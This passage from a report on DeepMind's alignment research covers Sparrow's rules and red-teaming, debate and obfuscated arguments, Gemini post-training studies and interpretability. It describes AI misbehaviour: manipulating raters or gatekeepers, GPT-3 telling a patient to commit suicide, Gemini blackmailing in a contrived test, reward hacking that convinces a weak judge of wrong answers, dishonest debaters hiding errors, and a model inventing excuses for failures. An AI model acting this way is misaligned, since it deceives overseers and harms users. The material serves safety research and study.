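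Kenton and colleagues also worried about manipulation, where a system might flatter, frighten or pressure people into doing what benefits it. They were especially concerned about systems that manipulate the people who rate them, or that talk a human gatekeeper into giving them internet access. They admitted that their definition of manipulation was broad enough to include some harmless entertainment.

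"Alignment of Language Agents" also warned that language models could produce harmful content and game their objectives, and it gave an example of each. When a group of doctors tested OpenAI's GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it answered a question about whether to commit suicide with "I think you should." In the other example, agents trained to negotiate with copies of themselves developed a language that worked for negotiating but that people couldn't understand.

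Kenton and colleagues had few remedies to offer. Researchers had tried the main proposals for helping people judge AI systems only in toy settings.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind soon had large language models of its own to study. It announced Gopher in December 2021, and the next year its researchers turned a later model, Chinchilla, into a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how they trained Sparrow to answer questions helpfully, correctly and harmlessly. Geoffrey Irving, who led the Scalable Alignment Team, was one of the project's supervisors.

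Sparrow learned from people's preferences, much as the simulated robots had in 2017. But people can easily prefer an answer without noticing that it is false or harmful. The researchers therefore asked people separately about specific kinds of bad behavior, and had Sparrow show evidence for its factual claims.

The researchers wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, such as not to make threats, claim to have feelings or offer financial advice. The original chatbot, Chinchilla prompted with a written example of a good conversation, rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so they based the rules on published work about harmful language instead of on the model's own mistakes. They also consulted a legal expert about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice.

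Paid participants read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. In a separate task, they received a single rule, tried to trick the chatbot into breaking it, and judged whether they had succeeded.

Specific rules made these judgments more consistent. Agreement between raters was 0.53 when they judged specific harms and 0.37 when they judged whether the same conversations were harmful in general, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. However, of 566 conversations in which people looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 contained harms that none of the specific rules mentioned.

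### Two reward models and a search engine

The two jobs produced data for two reward models. The preference model predicted which reply people would choose. The rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was the sum of its preference score and its average rule score, after rescaling, plus smaller rewards for concise and valid replies. It trained on ordinary questions, conversations with people who were trying to trick it, hostile questions written by a language model, and conversations with itself.

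Sparrow could also write a search query. A program sent the query to Google and returned a passage of up to 500 characters from a web page. Sparrow used the passage to write its answer, which appeared beside the passage so that readers could check it.

The best version wrote eight candidate replies each time, four without searching and four from search results. It then showed the one with the highest value of

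eᵖ / (eᵖ + eᵐ) × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

Here p is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and fᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. Suppose there are only two rules. A reply with p one point above m gets 0.73 for preference. If its chances of following the rules are 0.9 and 0.4, the second factor is √0.36 = 0.6, and the total is 0.44. A reply with an average preference score gets 0.5 for preference, and if it has a 0.95 chance of following each rule, its total is 0.475, so Sparrow shows this reply instead of the first.

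With more rules, each one counts for less. If a reply is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 10 percent chance of following the 23rd, it loses less than a tenth of its score.

### What the attackers found

When participants tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. The original chatbot broke the rules about three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. The original chatbot scored 61 percent when it had to search for every answer, but 71 percent when it could choose among eight candidates, as Sparrow did. Much of the improvement therefore came from picking the best of several answers rather than further training.

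A supported answer can still be false, because the web page may be wrong. In a small check of ordinary conversations, the researchers rated about 80 percent of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They added that anyone trying to find false answers could do so easily.

Training didn't help with every rule, and Sparrow remained vulnerable on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes. Search results, including forum posts, could supply convincing support for a bad answer. The researchers had also collected less data on these subjects to protect the raters' well-being. Many of the people who chose the best replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without knowing it. In a separate comparison, training on preferences alone made the chatbot more popular but also more likely to break rules.

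Social bias got worse. On one set of ambiguous questions about people from different groups, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often. The rules couldn't catch this kind of problem because they apply to individual conversations. A chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people asked about notable scientists.

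Even the researchers found single conversations hard to judge. When a user asked for help finding a boyfriend, Sparrow replied in part that it was clearly not male. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it hadn't, and another noticed that Sparrow had failed to explain that it has no gender. Glaese and colleagues thought difficult cases generally need this kind of discussion, and hoped that AI systems could eventually take part in it.

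### Why Sparrow was never a product

Irving told VentureBeat (*Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*) that DeepMind had held Sparrow back because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". The company described Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept. The researchers had worked only in English and considered their rules a way to test the method, not a complete set for real use. Irving also said that DeepMind's researchers shouldn't be the only people deciding the rules.

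In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that Hassabis planned to make Sparrow more widely available that year. A month later, a merger created Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Sparrow's raters judged whole replies, but when a problem takes several steps, people can also judge each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on math problems for schoolchildren.

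In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model that had learned only from final answers correctly answered 12, but its working stated that there are two days in a day. The researchers therefore measured both how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a correct answer contained a faulty step.

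All the models started from the same language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained some on their own solutions that had reached the correct answer, and others on complete solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and selected one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. The researchers trained one kind of reward model to predict whether the final answer would be correct, and another on people's judgments of where a solution first went wrong.

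| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Final-answer reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Final-answer reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
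| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from a final-answer reward model | Final-answer reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from a step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Feedback on final answers was nearly as good as human solutions at producing correct answers and took far less labeling, but it left many more faulty steps. The best earlier error rates were 16.8 percent for final answers and 14 percent for reasoning.

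Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers did about as well as one trained on steps. Its predictions matched people's judgments of the steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than solving the whole problem.

The differences between the lowest error rates mean little. Human raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 3.4 percent figure would be 0 if both raters had to find a fault, and 6.8 percent if one was enough.

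Mathematics is also well suited to feedback on final answers, because a wrong step rarely leads to the right result. In other work, bad behavior can improve the result, as when the recommender gained clicks by making its users angry. Judging each action separately, an idea that MONA developed in 2025, removes that incentive, though people have to understand the actions to judge them. An engineer can measure a computer chip's power use without understanding every decision in its layout, but couldn't give useful feedback on the decisions they don't understand.

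### The turn to Gemini

When DeepMind's alignment team moved to language models, it did not at first work on Google's products. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) lists the team's main bets as amplified oversight, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. A separate group, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for the then-current models.

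In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar announced that a fairly new research area, Deep Alignment, was working on Gemini's immediate problems. The team had previously avoided these problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor guides to future risk, and had concentrated on ideas that might still work for superhuman AI. Deep Alignment researchers look for projects that are likely to matter for future systems, then work with Gemini staff to put the results into production. Sparrow had also used an up-to-date model, but it remained a research system.

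Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change:

- Today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will substantially accelerate AI research that alignment methods have a good chance of carrying over.
- Choices made now may shape later systems, as they may have done with models' habit of reasoning in readable text.
- If progress is very fast, a Gemini model of the near future may itself drive AI research, and the team would need to have aligned that model.

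The value of working on present models depends partly on whether AI research speeds up soon. If it does, a method that works for only the next generation or two of models could still be very valuable. If the speedup is many years away, the team could spend a lot of effort on methods that later models make obsolete.

### Why deleting bad examples fails

Shah and Farquhar list three post-training studies as Deep Alignment work, all of which the interpretability researchers wrote up. The first, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, traced most of Gemini's safety behavior to the stages before reinforcement learning. The result also held on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users, and the researchers concluded that supervised fine-tuning is a good place to intervene.

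Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting training examples that show bad behavior, an obvious intervention, often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three such behaviors in Gemini: expressing distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressing doubt that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

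Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, known as the teacher. To find out whether the habits came from the teacher, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a different language model. In one version, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. In another, the researchers kept Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the original ones. The distress depended much less on which model wrote them.

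The researchers then looked at smaller groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to cause date confusion. Using the original answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail and the 540 prompts where at least one answer involved role-play.

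Something in the remaining examples evidently replaces what the filter removed. The model might learn from milder examples that the filter missed, or it might infer from the rest what kind of assistant it is supposed to be and behave accordingly. It isn't clear from the experiments which explanation is right, but they do suggest a practical remedy of replacing bad answers with good ones from a different teacher instead of only deleting them.

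The blackmail result is harder to interpret than the date confusion. The researchers think Gemini blackmails in the test largely because it tends to role-play, so the test may measure that tendency more than a willingness to harm anyone. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts that one of the models had refused also increased blackmail, although those answers made up less than 1 percent of the data.

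### Teaching Gemini good traits

The third study, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried to add good behavior. Researchers described the traits they wanted and used the description to generate two kinds of training material. The first was invented blog posts, emails, research papers and online discussions about a world in which Gemini has these traits. Gemini 3 Flash trained on them during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The second was conversations in which an assistant shows the traits while advising on difficult situations. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers with instructions to display a trait, and the researchers removed the instructions before training.

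The researchers tested whether the results held in settings unlike the training conversations, which each had only one question and one answer. In one test, the model played a therapist while another AI system, playing a client, tried to get it to confirm delusions. In others, it was pressured to break rules while using software tools, or faced a threat to its autonomy. Another AI system spent five turns trying to make the model violate particular traits.

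Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results in all four tests, mildly to significantly. Midtraining on the documents helped in most of them, and often added to the benefit of the conversations. The model's general abilities stayed about the same.

This took many attempts. The researchers tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests, using examples that each looked sensible, but it began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" So they built a program that looks for patterns across a whole dataset. In one dataset, too many answers began by validating the user's feelings, and the researchers suspected that this encouraged the model to confirm delusions. Removing those examples reduced the share of the model's answers that validated feelings from 26 to 20 percent, but didn't make the model any less likely to confirm delusions.

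Midtraining was especially difficult. For weeks it produced no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities. The damage could be mistaken for success, because a model that has forgotten how to use a tool may invent an excuse for not using it, which looks like a principled refusal. Early versions could also describe the desired traits better than before without reliably showing them in conversation.

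### Will the methods work on stronger models?

The document experiment is good evidence that training can carry over to new situations. A model that had practiced only giving advice also behaved better when it used tools and when another system pressed it over several turns. The experiment is much weaker evidence about stronger models, because it trained only Gemini 3 Flash. A direct test would apply the same training to several generations of Gemini and measure whether the benefit shrinks.

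The study of filters gives some support to the idea that early choices have lasting effects. Gemini 3 Flash picked up habits from answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so if developers train future models on answers from present ones, both good and bad traits could persist.

Reinforcement learning might undo the benefits if developers use it differently in later models. A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that a model trained heavily to pursue goals might still describe itself as well behaved while hacking the systems that monitor it. The experiment partly answers this objection because it measured actions as well as words, but it didn't train the model this way for long after it gained the new traits.

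Stronger models may also fail in ways that weaker ones can't. In the filter study, Olmo almost never blackmailed anyone, but it also almost never identified the opportunity to do so. A current Gemini model could likewise pass a test because it misses an option that its successor would identify.

All these methods also need a person or model that can recognize good behavior. Glaese and colleagues limited their claims for Sparrow's training to harms that raters can spot without much help. In the document experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised the example answers, so any fault it failed to detect could end up in the training data.

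## Can debate between AIs help people judge work they cannot check?

### Two debaters and a judge

Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions where a judge can't recognize a good answer without help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while they were at OpenAI. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person who knows less than either of them then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

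In one example, a person asks two AI debaters where to go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the person's mind.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, training copies of a model to debate each other should reward honesty. Developers need the debates only during training, and afterward the model can answer questions without debating.

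A debate can settle a question far too large for the judge to check because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when the correct answer is 78,498. The debater must then say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures has to be wrong. The opponent points to a wrong one, the debater splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds only a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

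Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their only experiment tested debate on a much simpler task. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debaters chose the pixels.

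In DeepMind's 2018 agenda on reward modeling, Leike and colleagues questioned whether telling the truth in a debate would still be easier than lying when facts are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters who were better than they were at persuasion and deception. The team took up debate after Irving joined DeepMind. Debate relies on an opponent with a reason to find fault, whereas recursive reward modeling relies on trustworthy assistants and MONA relies on short-sighted training.

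### A weak judge and two strong debaters

Before training any models to debate, the team tested whether debates between existing models helped a weaker model judge which answer was correct. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself each served as the judge. The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer.

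In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program confirmed that their quotations from it were real. Five tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the ninth used images. In these six tasks, the debaters had no extra information, so any advantage over the judge had to come from greater ability.

The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answered without help. In the other, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

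| Tasks | Debate compared with one adviser | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | Debate was better. | Debate was better for every judge except Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article was better still. |
| Text questions, no hidden article | Debate was better. | GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro about the same. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. |
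| Questions with images | Debate was better. | There was no clear difference. |

Kenton and colleagues consider the single adviser a weak competitor to debate because it argued for so many wrong answers, so they also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct for 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges who heard only an adviser tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also a few more right ones. This is a point in favor of debate as a training method, because a judge who accepts whatever the AI already believes will reinforce its mistakes.

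The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve came from a logic task, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from a test of common misconceptions, where half the errors involved ambiguous questions.

In their 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues acknowledged that debate had worked less well than it should in theory. A judge who hears a good debate about a hidden article should be about as accurate as one who reads the article, but the judges they tested were much less accurate. Stronger debaters made the judges only slightly more accurate, and that effect must be large for debate to work with superhuman AI. The team thought the arguments were good but the judging was poor, so it planned to train better judges first and then the debaters.

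Using models in place of human judges may have put debate at a disadvantage. Evidence for this comes from an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which each person judged only one debate.

### One false step among many

In the debate about counting primes, the opponent always knew which half was wrong, but real debaters may not. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run between people, many of them about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to find.

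For example, a dishonest debater might claim that 8,051 is prime, although it equals 83 × 97. Any number that isn't prime has a factor other than 1 that is no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. The debater could split the numbers from 2 to 89 into eight groups of 11 and claim, for each group, that it contains no factor of 8,051. Seven of these claims are true, but the one about 79 to 89 is false because that group contains 83.

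Anyone with a calculator can find this error, but suppose the number has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that one of the eight claims is false. Neither knows which one, because repeatedly finding the false claim would factor the number, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time.

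The opponent can only guess which of the eight claims is false, so it has a one in eight chance of being right. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen claim into eight smaller ones, and the opponent has to guess again. After three rounds, the chance that every guess was correct is 1 in 512. In nearly every debate, the judge ends up checking a true statement and the dishonest debater wins, a failure known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

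Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to build such arguments. The debater keeps adding relevant subclaims that are probably true if its answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, five independent subclaims of this kind have only about a 1 in 32 chance of all being true, but the debater doesn't know which are false.

The judge can't reject long arguments whenever someone suspects an error, because honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the number puzzle would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain why the factors are hard to find. They found no similar way to expose the misleading physics arguments.

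Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in the AI's own terms and still be far too long to write out for a person. Writing it out would be like a programmer having to document how and why every piece of the code works.

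### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

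In the last round, the prover's reward is

a × (t − p)

where p is the estimator's probability and t is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. The prover sets a to 1 if it says the probability is too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Take the 617-digit number again, and suppose for simplicity that a person can check any one of the eight claims. The estimator knows that exactly one is false, so it gives each a probability of 7/8, or 0.875. The prover picks a claim and says this is too low. It can't find the false claim either, so it gains 0.125 seven times out of eight and loses 0.875 the other time:

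7/8 × 0.125 − 1/8 × 0.875 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns the dishonest prover nothing on average, because it has hidden the error so well that it can't show which probability is wrong.

Before the last round, the rules check whether the estimator's answers are consistent. The estimator has said that the number is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the eight claims is false. These answers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing here either. The prover also gets a reward at the start if the estimator considers the prover's answer likely, but a false answer doesn't get that reward in this case.

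An honest prover can still beat a dishonest estimator. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it can either keep its estimates low until a person checks the last claim, or raise them in a later round and contradict itself. The prover gains in both cases, and this gain outweighs any earlier losses because later rewards are larger.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee for honest provers requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

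Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the prover claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, so in the worst case a 1 percent chance of error in each step makes the proof certain to fail.

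The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. If either condition fails, the estimator can still defeat false answers, but correct answers may lose too. The method could therefore reject a sound proof, because the proof depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

The estimator in the theorem can manage with computing power comparable to the prover's only if each round has few subclaims, because the bound on its work grows at least eightfold with every subclaim added to a round. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct one, because that requires the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator. The guarantee covers average results over many questions, and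 it doesn't solve the problem of people making systematic errors when they judge the final claims.

The original paper had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. A version dated July 2026 corrects it.

Even a correct theorem would be only part of the case for trusting an AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four things developers would have to show: that the system has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some mistakes.

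### People checking facts with AI help

DeepMind has also studied how people use AI help on a task they already find difficult. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to decide whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The raters, who could research the sentences online, were right 75.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 87.7 percent for an AI fact-checker with a search engine.

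People still helped where the AI was unsure. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its valid verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

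The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only search results with quoted evidence clearly helped, raising individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

Raters trusted the AI too much when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. Their accuracy rose to 86 percent when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall benefit. Raters also relied too much on a verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasoning. In the laboratory's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

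The researchers also tried a simple form of debate, in which raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This avoided overtrust but didn't make the raters' judgments more accurate, and raters may have ignored it. The debate was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

Accuracy reached 91.3 percent when the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the results, which may have made the method look better than it is.

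In a later round, unaided raters averaged 82.7 percent, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. Showing raters the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep adapting the help they give as raters improve.

### Training models to debate

The 2024 experiments couldn't show what happens when models are trained to win debates. Researchers outside DeepMind soon trained models this way, and *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on their work, reports that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. DeepMind's team was running its own experiments, but Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the team had not yet published them.

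The following month, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment that trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult math problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. It read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favorable votes became the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution and earned the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

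Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 percent while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

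The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left less room for a careful argument. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge during training unless designers restrict them in some way.

The experiment is good evidence that debate can make a weak judge harder to fool, at least in mathematics. It doesn't test the theorem about probabilities, because the critic attacked solutions instead of estimating how likely each subclaim was to be true. It also had no human judges, and the judge wasn't completely outmatched, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

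Most of the team's experiments were unpublished as of July 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many versions of debate it tried or how often they failed. The published work leaves open whether people can reliably judge debaters trained to persuade them, and whether such debaters will learn to hide errors in obfuscated arguments. It also doesn't show whether debate training works for open-ended research, where developers have no answer key for checking whether the judge has been fooled.

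## What did looking inside models achieve, and why did the approach change?

### A circuit in Chinchilla

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, hoping to find evidence of reasoning that the model doesn't reveal in what it writes, which is all that a judge in a debate sees. One method, circuit analysis, involves finding the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior and working out what each part does. Most early circuit analysis used small models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied it to DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

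Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The model has to determine which answer is right and then give its letter, and the second step is harder for language models than it sounds. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26 percent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing, but scored 32 percent when graded on the text of the answers instead. The full model chose the right letter 68 percent of the time. The researchers investigated only how the model finds the letter, not how it determines which answer is right.

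Chinchilla has 80 layers. Each contains 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers calculated how much each part directly raised the score of the correct letter. 45 parts (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. They checked this with activation patching. For example, they could give Chinchilla a question whose answer was A, but replace the outputs of those 45 parts with the outputs from a question whose answer was C. Chinchilla then usually answered C.

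The most interesting parts were the "correct letter" heads. Other heads first carry information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt. A correct letter head compares this information with the four labels and raises the score of the one that matches. The researchers could compress the compared information to three numbers per token without making the heads less effective. These numbers seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third item".

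The heads use position in a list together with something specific to the usual letters. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three numbers reproduced only a third to a half of the usual effect. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla did badly.

The researchers also had no satisfying explanation for why the two parts with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched individually. Later parts of a network can compensate for a change to an earlier one, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Explaining the last steps of one narrow skill took a great deal of manual work. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that interpretability would eventually help detect deceptive alignment, but checking a whole model this way would be impractical without automation.

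### Splitting activity into features

Attention heads and neurons are awkward units to study because a single one can have several unrelated functions. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that takes in the model's activity at one layer, for one token, and tries to reproduce it:

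f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x is the model's activity, a list of 3,584 numbers in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models. The encoder (W and b) converts x into a much longer list, f, which had about 131,000 entries in some of the team's experiments. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and each positive entry is the strength of an active feature. The decoder (V and c) has a fixed pattern for every feature. It multiplies each active feature's pattern by the feature's strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.

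Training reduces the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the approximation, and the second is a penalty on active features. Increasing λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features, which makes them easier for people to follow, but it also loses more of the information in x. After training, researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

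The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of its features. Suppose a feature should have a strength of 10, its pattern has length 1, and λ is 2. Using 10 gives no error but a penalty of 20. Using 9 gives an error of 1 and a penalty of 18, for a total of 19, so training favors 9 over the correct value of 10.

In 2024 the team published two designs that fix this. The gated autoencoder determines which features are active separately from how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first step. It needed about half as many active features to reproduce a model's activity equally well. The JumpReLU autoencoder sets a feature to zero when its strength is below that feature's threshold. Its penalty is λ times the number of active features, regardless of their strength. In the example, the loss is now 2 for a strength of 10 and 3 for a strength of 9, so training no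 longer favors understating the strength.

Counting active features has its own weakness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that some JumpReLU features were active on a large share of tokens and often had no clear meaning. The penalty depends only on the average number of active features per token, so two features that are each active on 10 percent of tokens receive the same total penalty as one that is active on 20 percent and another that is never active. The researchers added a penalty on the squared frequencies, which sum to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in the first case and 0.2² = 0.04 in the second. This removed most of the overactive features and made the approximation only slightly less accurate.

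In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers said their two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to understand the autoencoders better. In 2024 they released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. It covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which few academic groups could have afforded. The release let outside researchers study these models without training their own autoencoders.

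### A simple probe does better

By 2025 the team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders without knowing how useful they were. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare with the features that autoencoders find, so Smith and colleagues compared the autoencoders with the simplest common alternative on a practical task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful.

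That alternative is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features from an autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it should have to use the features that matter rather than any pattern that happens to distinguish its training examples.

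The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts given to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

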